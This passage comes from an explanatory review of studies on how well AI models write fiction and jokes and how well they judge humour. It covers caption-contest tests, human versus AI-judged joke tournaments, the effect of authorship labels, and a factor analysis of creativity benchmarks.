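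That explanation fits the experts' complaints about prompted GPT-4o, which also explained too much. But the company chose these checks, and no human readers took part in them. A chapter may also leave a mystery open because the model lost track of it, since the model often departed from its own plans. Its first chapters scored 73% for following their chapter plans, its second chapters 65%, and the last ones tested 51%. The researchers themselves consider this too unreliable for writing whole books.

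### True and believed authorship

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested separately how a story's true author and its believed author affect readers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely.

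On average, participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories that they believed a person had written. An experiment with only truthful labels might therefore find no difference between human and AI stories even if readers liked the AI's writing more, because their preference for human authors could offset it.

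The finding about belief is stronger than the one about true authorship, because the researchers could give the same story either label. The finding about true authorship depends on which stories they used. About 280 readers per story were enough to measure the popularity of these six stories quite precisely, but three human-written stories are too few to represent everything people write. A different three might have beaten ChatGPT's.

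Other experiments also found that people rate stories lower when they are labelled as AI-written. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported this effect whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study in which this bias was very hard to overcome. The Florida researchers found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as the human ones, whereas the Villanova participants rated the AI stories higher. This difference might reflect better models, but the two experiments used different stories, so it does not measure progress.

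Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers only unlabelled passages, so they could not tell how many would still choose the AI passages after learning that an AI wrote them. Labels may matter less for persuasive messages and jokes, as a later section discusses.

### Particular books or a stronger model?

Experts chose GPT-4o's writing for quality 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after. Fine-tuning did not make the model larger, so most of that gain probably came from training on the author's books. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers 50 authors and the second only 30, and because the fine-tuned passages had the extra checks and corrections.

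Training on more of an author's text did not seem to help. The amount ranged from 0.9 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk, and it had almost no relation to how often readers chose the AI passage, for either quality or style. A small amount of an author's writing was apparently enough, although the study had only one AI passage per author and could have missed a modest benefit from more text.

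General readers preferred prompted passages from GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to the human ones 62% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on particular books raised this to only 70%, but it made far more difference to experts' preferences and to how well the model captured an author's style.

The choice of base model mattered too. When the models were given the same prompt, experts chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages for quality 43% of the time, more than twice as often as GPT-4o's. Both were among the leading models of 2024, so the gap may have more to do with how their developers trained them to write than with general capability. Newer models might need less fine-tuning to satisfy experts. To test this, researchers would have to fine-tune small and large models on the same books and have human readers compare their writing with that of untuned models. Automated leaderboards compare many more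 models, but mostly use AI judges.

The Pageshift model offers some evidence that writing good fiction does not require high general capability. After training on books, it solved only about half the problems in a well-known set of primary-school mathematics questions, yet it passed more of the storytelling checks than GPT-5.5. If human readers agreed with those checks, a small model with the right training could write better novels than a much more capable chatbot.

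## Judging and writing jokes

A joke takes seconds to read, so researchers can collect many more human verdicts on jokes than on stories. They have used these verdicts to test how well models judge and write jokes. Models now explain jokes well but are much worse at predicting which joke people will prefer. Whether models' own jokes are as funny as human ones depends largely on who wrote the human ones.

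### The New Yorker caption contest

Every week, The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and asks readers to supply one. Editors choose the finalists, and the public votes. The contest gives researchers thousands of captions for each cartoon and a record of which ones people liked.

Hessel, Marasovic and colleagues (2023) turned this record into tests of humour judgement in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*. In the matching test, a model picks which of five captions was written for a cartoon. In the ranking test, it picks which of two captions for the same cartoon people preferred. The best model that worked from the picture matched 62% of cartoons correctly, compared with 94% for people and 20% for guessing.

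Models have since become much better at matching. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 83%. On the same test, 21 people with no special experience scored 53%, and a professional caption writer scored 100%. Whether o3 is far better or clearly worse than humans at this test therefore depends on which people it is compared with.

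In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues describe HumorBench, which tests whether a model understands a joke without asking it to judge how funny the joke is. The model reads a description of a cartoon and its caption, then explains the joke. The researchers listed the facts that a correct explanation of each joke must contain, 499 in total for about 300 cartoons. In one cartoon, a politician gives a speech to animals in a forest, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that "weasel" is an insult for politicians and that it also refers to the animal here.

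The explanations by o3 contained 87.5% of the required facts, and those by three other leading models of early 2025 contained about 80%. GPT-4o graded the explanations and, compared with human experts, wrongly accepted about 15% of the missing facts and wrongly rejected about 7% of those present. These errors probably make the scores of strong models too low, although Narad and colleagues conclude that the scores are upper bounds. If a set of explanations contains 90 of 100 facts, the grader will wrongly reject about six of the 90 and wrongly accept only one or two of the other ten, for a score of about 86.

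Skill at explaining jokes seems to draw on general reasoning. On HumorBench, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for V3, the model it was built from. R1-Zero, whose reasoning training covered only mathematics, science and similar problems, did nearly as well as R1. HumorBench scores also correlated with scores on a test of graduate-level science (0.74), though apparently across only nine models. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when the researchers let it reason for longer.

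### Training a model to prefer the right caption

The ranking test is harder for models because two captions can both make sense. Vural and colleagues tried to improve open models' choices by teaching them how caption writers think. Their method is based on an old theory of humour, in which a joke presents something incongruous, then resolves it in an unexpected way.

They first trained the models further on caption-writing guides and discussions among caption writers, then on worked explanations. One explanation is for a cartoon of a giant amoeba in an airline seat next to an annoyed man. It first describes what is out of place, a microscopic creature taking up a passenger's space, and then covers five captions in turn. "Mind if I cut through?" fails because the man is pointing at the amoeba, not trying to get past it. The chosen caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should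 have bought two seats," which resolves the incongruity by treating the amoeba as an inconsiderate passenger.

Finally, the models practised on more questions and received a reward for each correct answer. When an answer was correct, a small AI judge could add points for reasoning that referred to the important details in the picture and followed caption writers' advice on style.

The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. The last two columns come from harder ranking tests, in which the two captions finished the public vote in the places shown.

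| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Non-expert people | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Professional caption writer | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| The same model after training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

On the main ranking test, the trained model predicted people's preferences better than the non-experts did (76.1% to 65.6%). But it did no better than guessing when it had to tell captions ranked in the 30s from captions ranked in the 300s. Nobody else did much better, and the professional agreed with the public less than half the time. The public's ranking of these captions may be partly luck, or voters may like different captions from the professional.

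Before the training, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen did barely better on the main ranking test than the 7-billion-parameter version, scoring 55.6% against 55.1%. The larger model gained much more from the same training, rising to 76.1% while the smaller one rose to 64.4%.

Practice with rewards seems to have improved Vural and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model more than worked explanations did, although they call the explanations the main source of improvement. The explanations alone raised the model's matching score from 42.7% to 47.0%, while practice alone raised it to 56.7%. Practice alone also helped more on the ranking test, though the model reached 64.4% only with all three stages.

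### Five models play Cards Against Humanity

A model trained on the caption contest learns what one magazine's audience likes. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, tested models without such training on much cruder humour. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with an absurd or offensive card. The researchers took 4,947 rounds from an online version, in which a player had picked the funniest of ten cards. They gave the same choice to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model saw every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

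The models picked the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Claude did best, but a rule that ignored the sentence and always picked the card with the best record in other games matched the player's choice in 19%. The models agreed with each other more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds depending on the pair.

Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a sense of humour that differs from people's. But the models may agree more with each other simply because five models vary less than hundreds of players with different tastes. The data can't rule this out. Each round has only one player's choice, so we don't know how often two players would agree. If they agreed in 20% of rounds, a model that chose exactly as a typical player does would also match the player's choice in only 20%.

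Still, the models shared some preferences. Every model except GPT-5.2 chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for human players. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than the players did. Models also favoured certain positions in the list. DeepSeek, for instance, often picked the third card. These position preferences cannot explain the agreement between models, because the researchers reshuffled the cards between two showings and compared one model's choice from the first with another's from the second.

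### Jokes by models and by people

To test humour production, researchers have people rate new jokes without knowing who wrote them. *How funny is ChatGPT?* (Gorenz and Schwarz, 2024) reports two early experiments of this kind. In one, ChatGPT 3.5 and ordinary people did the same comic tasks, such as inventing a new meaning for an acronym or completing an insult about a friend's singing. Raters found ChatGPT's jokes funnier on average, and it beat between 63% and 87% of the human writers, depending on the task. In the other, ChatGPT wrote headlines in the style of The Onion, a satirical newspaper with professional writers, and readers found them about as funny as the published ones.

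Most people are not very funny on demand, so outperforming them did not require great skill. The Onion's writers are much funnier, but a satirical headline is one of the easiest forms of professional comedy to imitate because it is short and follows a recognisable formula.

A newer study with more capable models reached a less flattering result. In *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game, players get a topic or a picture and reply with a funny line. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, collected topics and human answers from two websites where people compete at the game. For each topic, they took the answers with the most votes, an average number and the fewest. They added one answer from each of three models, a deliberately serious answer, and a popular answer to a different topic. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 on funniness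 and five other qualities, and the models then rated the same answers. These are the average scores for funniness:

| Answer | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.1, serious on purpose | 0.98 | 1.40 |
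| Human, from a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 |

People rated all three models' answers funnier than the least popular human answers but less funny than the average ones. Gemini's came close to the average, but the most popular human answers were clearly funnier.

GPT-4.1 as a judge rated all three models' answers above the best human ones. It also gave 2.41 to off-topic answers, which people found the least funny of all. Sakabe and colleagues explain this by noting that people's funniness ratings were most closely related to empathy, meaning how relatable an answer was, while the models' ratings were most closely related to novelty, and off-topic answers are unexpected.

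In one topic, players had to tear up a coupon and say a line. The most popular human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" The reader has to work out that a funeral home has given a mourner a discount on their next visit, and can then easily imagine being offended. GPT-4.1 answered, "So, this makes it zero calories now, right?" That is also unexpected, but it is hard to imagine why anyone would say it. People rated the first answer 3.00 for empathy and the second 1.25.

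Sakabe and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to a lack of empathy. This is consistent with the scores, since empathy was one of the largest differences between the models and the best human answers. But it does not explain why Gemini fell short of the average human answers, because their empathy scores were almost the same (2.05 for Gemini and 2.10 for the humans). It is also uncertain whether empathy makes a joke funnier, since raters may find a joke more relatable because they enjoy it.

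### Tournaments between models

Most comparisons of models' jokes use no human writers or judges. HumorRank, the tournament by Ajayi and Mitra, gave nine models 400 varied prompts and 300 news headlines. Each model wrote one joke for each, and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared every pair of jokes written for the same prompt or headline, making 25,200 comparisons. The judge also had to name the comic devices in the winning joke and the losing joke's faults, such as a cliché or a weak punchline.

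These are the Bradley-Terry ratings:

| Model | Varied prompts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,315 | 1,308 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,242 | 1,157 |
| HumorGen-7B | 1,098 | 1,093 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,054 | 1,038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,024 | 1,115 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 1,010 | 1,015 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 943 | 977 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 792 | 761 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 524 | 537 |

A second AI judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ordered only two of the 36 pairs of models differently from the first on each set of prompts. The researchers also tried mostly pairing models of similar standing, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This took a third as many comparisons, and the two judges agreed nearly as much.

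Ajayi and Mitra conclude that humour does not depend on scale alone. HumorGen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, beat general models with 32, 70 and 120 billion. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is the same size and finished last, so HumorGen's special training must have made a large difference. However, among the four open general models in the table whose names give their size, the largest came first and the smallest came last.

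To train the small model in *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. The larger models wrote in six comic personalities, including a cynic, a neurotic and a lover of puns, so that the jokes would vary. Llama 3.3 70B then ranked the jokes for each prompt, and the small model learned from the top ten.

The small model did not outperform GPT-5, the leading proprietary model in the tournament, or Kimi K2, a far larger open model that wrote more than half of the small model's training jokes. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the varied prompts but not on the headlines. This is a good result for a model that can run on a single graphics card, but much of its skill comes from the larger models whose jokes it was trained on. Ajayi and Mitra did not give a large model the same training, so the experiment cannot show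 that the choice of training jokes matters more than size.

The choice of judge may also have helped the small model. Llama selected HumorGen's training jokes and later judged the tournament, so the small model had learned to write the kind of joke this judge picks. The second judge did not select any training jokes, but it belongs to the same family as one of the two teacher models.

In another experiment, the researchers trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They think stand-up depends on live delivery and reads badly on the page. The AI judge may also be biased towards jokes in the style of other AI models, and only ratings from human readers could settle that.

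### Disagreement among human raters

In HumorRank, Ajayi and Mitra had three people compare 90 pairs of jokes. The raters' agreement was 0.416, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Llama's choices matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's. For HumorGen, three raters judged 60 pairs, and all three agreed on only 31.7% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The AI judge picked the same joke as the human consensus in 35 of these 60 pairs (58.3%), which Ajayi and Mitra describe as well above chance. But if ties were not allowed, random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. Both sets of raters saw mostly pairs in which both jokes were good, though, and people would probably agree more when comparing a good joke with a bad one.

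Low agreement among readers makes any ranking of joke writers less certain. If 75% of readers prefer one model's jokes, about 16 votes are enough to show it is ahead. If only 55% do, it takes about 400. This disagreement doesn't show up in an AI judge's ratings, because the judge applies one fairly stable set of preferences and can vote thousands of times. More votes from the same judge make the ratings more precise, but not a better guide to what people find funny.

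The ranking also depends on who votes. If 60% of readers enjoy puns and prefer model A, while the other 40% dislike puns and find model B funnier, model A will come first. A different audience could reverse the order.

### A joke contest with human voters

The largest contest with human judges was MWAHAHA (2025), short for Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Teams built systems to write short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for animated images. Each joke had to respond to a recent headline or include two words that rarely occur together.

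These rules made it hard to reuse old jokes, which had been a problem. Tikhonov and Ivanov's *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25.

Members of the public and paid participants compared the systems' jokes in pairs. According to MWAHAHA's results page, systems shared a rank when the votes could not reliably separate them. Even if the votes could not separate system A from B or B from C, they could still show that A was better than C.

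The official results in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) were disappointing for the 37 teams that submitted systems. The organisers' baseline, which used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light and fast model, tied for first place in every part of the contest. Some elaborate systems scored higher, but for most of them the difference could be due to chance.

The system by Tikhonov and Ivanov shared first place in English and ranked first in Chinese and second in Spanish. It had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 write 50 jokes for each prompt. After it discarded near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, a separate preference model chose the best one. Its English rating was 1,041, with a 95% interval from 1,009 to 1,064. If the ratings centre on 1,000, as is usual, voters would choose its joke over an average system's only 56% of the time.

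The contest included no jokes by people for comparison, and it took place in January 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better. It is still a useful check on the AI-judged tournament, because HumorRank's headline prompts came from the same contest. On those prompts, Llama's ratings imply that GPT-5 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% of the time. Human votes showed no reliable difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Pro, and a system that picked the best of 50 jokes by GPT-5 and two Claude models. The systems compared were not identical, but AI judging seems to produce much larger differences between joke writers than human voting does.

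### Why the studies disagree

ChatGPT 3.5 matched professional satirists in 2024, but a year later the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly short of average players of oogiri, a comedy game. Models surely did not become less funny in that year, and part of the explanation is who they competed against. Gorenz and Schwarz's ordinary participants wrote jokes because a researcher asked them to, while the oogiri players had chosen to compete at comedy in their free time.

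Unlike the models' answers, the players' most popular answers had also been selected from a larger set. On one of the two websites, each topic had at least 100 answers, and the researchers compared the winner with a model's only attempt. If funniness followed a bell curve, the best of 100 jokes would on average be 2.5 standard deviations funnier than a typical one, even if the same person wrote them all. A model might do much better if it made 100 attempts and someone could identify the best one. Selection does not explain why the models trailed the average answers, though, because those were not chosen for their popularity.

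The Onion's editors had also selected which headlines to print, and ChatGPT still did about as well, so the task probably matters more than selection here. A headline in a familiar style gives a model a pattern to follow. Half of the oogiri topics were pictures, and a good answer often depends on what a Japanese audience finds familiar. None of the studies gave the same models both tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

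Changing the judge can change the result for the same jokes. This is clearest in the oogiri ratings, where people rated Gemini's answers well below the best human ones but GPT-4.1 rated them above. Using GPT-4.1 as the only judge would have led to the conclusion that AI had surpassed the best human players.

### Do better judges write better jokes?

If models can produce many jokes but not tell which are funny, better judgement should make them funnier. Tikhonov and Ivanov built their system on this idea. They trained a preference model on people's choices between pairs of jokes, using 17 features such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. On jokes from their own website, it predicted 77% of people's choices. When they asked a language model which joke was better, its answers matched only 37% of people's choices. This is worse than guessing, which suggests either that the model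 tended to pick the less popular joke or that the researchers counted some unclear answers as wrong.

This large improvement in judgement did not produce a clear victory in the contest. The preference model may have been trained on the choices of people whose taste differed from that of the contest's voters. A version trained on Reddit votes predicted 83% of choices there but only 51% on the researchers' own site. The researchers had hoped to adjust the system to the contest's voters, but the rules did not allow it. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, also generated many jokes and ranked them with a smaller model, but that model was trained on synthetic ratings instead of people's choices.

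Training the joke-writing model on a judge's preferences has not helped much either. After HumorGen had learned from the top jokes, Ajayi and Mitra trained it on pairs of good and bad jokes, and its rating hardly changed. A related method that used the whole range of jokes made the model worse. Versions also trained on the larger models' reasoning tended to explain the joke instead of just telling it, and they usually ranked lower. An AI judge supplied all the preferences, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from human ones.

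Models that are better at judging jokes are not reliably better at writing them. Of the three models in the oogiri study, Claude Sonnet 4 gave ratings that agreed best with people's, with a correlation of 0.27, but people found its jokes the least funny. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the funniest jokes and was the worst judge, at 0.17. Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and all three were poor judges. Llama 3.3 70B is a more striking case. In HumorRank, it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but it finished eighth out of nine as a writer.

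Vural and colleagues report that their caption-ranking models can also write plausible captions without being trained to do so. They give examples but no blind comparison with captions from the same models before they were trained to rank. A direct test of whether skill at judging jokes helps produce better ones would use a good preference model to choose some jokes from a pool, pick others from the same pool at random, and have people vote between them.

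## 83 models on 67 tests of creativity

The oogiri study compared only three models and HumorRank nine, and neither tested whether the funnier models also wrote better stories. In *AGC-Bench* (July 2026), Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues gave 83 models 67 tests covering humour, story writing and several other skills. It is the largest study so far of whether creative skills go together in AI models. It found that models good at one kind of creative task are usually good at the rest, and that a single number, a general creativity factor, summarises most of the differences between them. These results describe the 83 models well, but they are much weaker evidence that the models have a single creative ability.

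### From 3,101 papers to 67 tests

Researchers have published hundreds of creativity tests for AI, but these use different prompts, scoring methods and models, so nobody could combine the results. Beaty and colleagues started with 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025. Language models screened the abstracts and looked for public data or code, and graduate students reviewed the remaining papers. These contained 497 different tests, of which 327 were relevant and easy enough to run. An AI agent began converting them to a common format, people checked its work, and 67 text tests were ready for the analysis. The collection therefore favours tests with public data and simple scoring.

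Three language models sorted the tests into six domains taken from research on human creativity, and the researchers settled disagreements. Here is one task from each domain:

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | List ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible |
| Problem solving | Open a stuck metal drawer with items such as scissors, a paint roller and an ice cube tray |
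| Science and technology | Suggest future research after reading parts of a scientific paper |
| Story writing | Write a scene in a photographic darkroom, narrated by an art student |
| Figurative language | Turn "I wrestled with this decision for years" into a metaphor |
| Humour | Write a funny observation about everyday life in the style of a Reddit forum |

Each model answered up to 50 questions per test, normally without reasoning first. The researchers kept each test's original scoring, so the results were in different units. To combine them, they expressed every score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 83 models, then averaged the scores within each domain.

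The selection rules allowed tests of judging creative work as well as producing it, and 40 of the 67 tests used a formula for scoring, such as whether the answer matched a reference answer. The humour score may therefore combine judging humour with producing it, which the last section found to be quite different skills.

### Lenient and severe judges

AI judges scored about two dozen of the tests. Each of 92,080 answers received ratings from two of three models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini). GPT-4.1 mini was much more lenient than the other two, so an answer could get a higher score just because GPT-4.1 mini was one of its raters.

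To correct this, Beaty and colleagues used a formula from research on human judges:

chance of at least a given rating = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (q − s)))

Here q is the quality of the answer, s is the judge's severity for that rating, and d is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones, all estimated from the ratings. If d = 1, an average answer (q = 0) has a 71% chance of reaching the rating with GPT-4.1 mini, whose typical severity was −0.90, and a 49% chance with Gemini, whose typical severity was 0.04. The formula treats this gap as a difference between the judges, so it doesn't change the estimate of the answer's quality.

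The correction barely changed the ranking of models, which correlated at 0.95 with a ranking from one judge. It also cannot remove a preference that all three judges share. The researchers trained a separate model, AGC-Judge, on the corrected ratings and had it score 718 stories from an older study. Human readers had rated GPT-4's stories at 2.94 out of 5 and human-written stories at 2.93. AGC-Judge gave GPT-4's stories 2.98 and the human-written ones 2.47, so some preference for AI writing probably survived the correction.

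The judges' ratings correlated least on the humorous observations (0.30) and most on one of the story-writing tests (0.88). A formula that adjusts for each judge's severity does not resolve disagreements about which jokes are funny.

### One factor from six scores

Factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that underlie many scores. Here it starts from a table with a row for each of the 83 models and a column for each of the six domains. The first step rescales each column so that its variance, a measure of how much the models differ, equals 1, which makes the total variance 6.

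The next step is to find the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most across models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue. If every pair of domains had the same correlation r, it would be

first eigenvalue = 1 + 5r

In *AGC-Bench*, the first eigenvalue for the six domains is 4.89. It would be 1 if the domains were unrelated and 6 if they were perfectly correlated. One factor therefore accounts for 81.5% (4.89/6) of the total variance, and the average correlation between two domains is about 0.78.

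The other five eigenvalues add up to 1.11, and none is above 0.47. A common rule is to keep only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, because a smaller one accounts for less variance than a single domain. A stricter check, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on random numbers. In 1,000 random tables of the same size, the first eigenvalue was below 1.53 about 95% of the time. Both rules give one factor for the six domains.

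Each domain's correlation with the factor is called its loading. The six loadings range from 0.87 to 0.94. Squaring them shows that each domain shares between 76% and 88% of its variance with the factor.

### Predicting a humour score from a story score

Beaty and colleagues conclude that a model's performance in one domain "reliably predicts its performance in the others". If story writing and humour correlate at the average of 0.78, a model whose story score is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.78 standard deviations above average on humour. The typical error of that prediction is about 0.63 standard deviations, so roughly one such model in ten would be below average at humour.

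The prediction is much less useful for choosing between similar models. If one model's story score is 0.2 standard deviations higher than another's, the first model will have the higher humour score only about 57% of the time. The scores also only rate models relative to one another, as in a joke tournament. The correlation does not show that training a model on fiction would improve its jokes.

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first overall, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but other models ranked clearly higher in some domains than in others. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was first at problem solving but not in the top five of any other domain. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has only 31 billion parameters, was ninth overall but made the top five for humour, figurative language, and science and technology.

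Some of these exceptions may be noise. The fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth overall and the ordinary version ranked 14th. If they are the same model run at different speeds, as the names suggest, two models of equal ability can rank eight places apart.

Exceptions are also more likely among the best models because they are closer in overall quality. If the shared factor's standard deviation were half as large among them as among all 83, and the differences specific to each domain stayed the same, the correlation between two domains would fall from 0.78 to about 0.47. A company choosing between leading models should therefore test them on the task it cares about.

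### Does the factor survive changes to the tests?

The researchers repeated the factor analysis in several ways. The last column of this table gives the correlation each pair of domains would have if all pairs correlated equally.

| Analysis | Domains | First eigenvalue | Variance explained | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 tests | 6 | 4.89 | 81.5% | 0.78 |
| After subtracting fluid reasoning | 6 | 4.61 | 76.8% | 0.72 |
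| Without story writing | 5 | 4.07 | 81.4% | 0.77 |
| Only tests scored by formulas | 5 | 3.68 | 73.6% | 0.67 |
| Only tests scored by AI judges | 5 | 4.28 | 85.5% | 0.82 |

They also drew 500 random sets of 60 models, and the first eigenvalue stayed between 4.74 and 5.05 in 95% of them.

The tests scored by formulas are the best evidence that the judges did not create the factor, because a judge's taste cannot affect them. Shared judges may still have strengthened it, since the domains correlated more closely on the AI-judged tests, even though there were only 23 and averaging over fewer tests usually leaves more noise. But the two sets contain different tasks, which could explain some of the gap.

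### Knowledge, reasoning and size

If the factor were just general capability under another name, it would be no surprise that stories and jokes go together. Beaty and colleagues therefore compared the overall creativity score with other measures:

| Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 57 | 0.62 |
| Fluid reasoning (letter-string puzzles) | 82 | 0.55 |
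| Total parameters | 42 | 0.69 |
| Active parameters | 42 | 0.37 |

Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In an ordinary letter-string puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd" and the solver must change "ijk" in the same way, to "ijl". The researchers used versions with shuffled alphabets or symbols so models could not rely on memorised sequences.

From these correlations, the researchers conclude that creativity is related to intelligence but separable from it. However, they subtracted only the letter-string score before repeating the factor analysis, and that score has one of the weaker correlations with creativity. The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, correlates with the creativity score at 0.77. If each domain correlates with the index to the same degree, the partial correlation formula gives a remaining correlation between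 two domains of roughly 0.6. This estimate is rough and the index is an imperfect measure, but the result suggests that much of the link between creative skills would remain after subtracting a broader measure of intelligence.

Developers disclose parameter counts only for open models, so the size comparison leaves out most of the leading ones. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their total parameters, called active parameters, for each word they process.

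The correlation of 0.69 with total parameters overstates how well size predicts creativity among similar models. It falls to 0.54 among the 22 models that use all their parameters, and to 0.33 among the 20 mixtures of experts, which could be due to chance. The combined figure is higher than either because mixtures of experts tend to be larger and more creative than the other models. They also tend to be newer, so better training could explain part of their lead in creativity.

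### A factor without a single ability

A factor summarises correlations and can arise in several ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares the question to a century-old dispute about human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that all the tests draw on a general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them.

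Thomson's idea can be applied to stories and jokes. Suppose each depends on ten small, unrelated and equally important skills, such as following instructions or guessing what a reader already knows. If stories and jokes share eight of those skills, story and humour scores will correlate at 0.8, close to the figure in *AGC-Bench*, even without any general creative ability.

Ordinary tests of AI models also produce a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One would therefore expect creative tasks to produce a single factor, whether or not models have a distinct capacity for creativity.

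Model size partly explains why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 language and reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after subtracting the effect of parameter count. The task most closely related to size tested humour judgement by having a model pick the edit that turns a film or band name into a joke.

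Release dates have a similar effect, because later models are better than early ones at most things, which makes any two skills look related. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and found that one factor explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, one factor still explained 77%. *AGC-Bench* covers models released between 2024 and 2026 and reports no such adjustment.

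Shared training data could also link the skills. Developers collect much of the same web text, which contains stories, jokes and science. A developer that gathers more of this text, or cleans it better, may improve its model at all three, even if the model learns each separately. The 83 models also provide less evidence than 83 unrelated people would, because they are not independent. Seven of the top 30 in *AGC-Bench*, for example, are versions of Claude.

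Random samples of 60 models do not help with these problems, because each sample still includes old and new models of different sizes. A better check would be to repeat the analysis among models of similar size, age and general capability.

### CreativityPrism and the opposite conclusion

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, had earlier concluded that success in one creative domain rarely carries over to another. They tested 17 models on eight tasks (nine in an earlier version) from three domains: creative writing, divergent thinking (coming up with varied and unusual ideas) and logical reasoning (creative mathematics and programming). They did not test humour.

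The tasks produced 17 different scores. The average correlation was 0.49 between scores from the same domain and 0.34 between scores from different domains. Measures of novelty correlated especially weakly with each other. One programming score counted techniques that no human solution had used, so broken code could score well. Low correlations can therefore reflect a poor measure instead of separate skills. Yet larger models may really improve in quality without improving in novelty. *CreativeBench* (2026), another programming test, found that they become more correct but less divergent.

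Much of the disagreement with *AGC-Bench* comes from averaging. Hou and colleagues compared individual scores, while Beaty and colleagues first averaged about 11 tests per domain, which cancels many of the quirks of single tests. If every domain has n scores, the correlation between two domain averages is

n × between / (1 + (n − 1) × within)

where "between" and "within" are the average correlations across and inside domains. With the *CreativityPrism* figures of 0.34 and 0.49, six scores per domain give a correlation of about 0.59, and 11 give 0.63. The actual domain averages in *CreativityPrism* correlate at between 0.62 and 0.68. This is still below 0.78, but chance could explain the rest of the gap with only 17 models.

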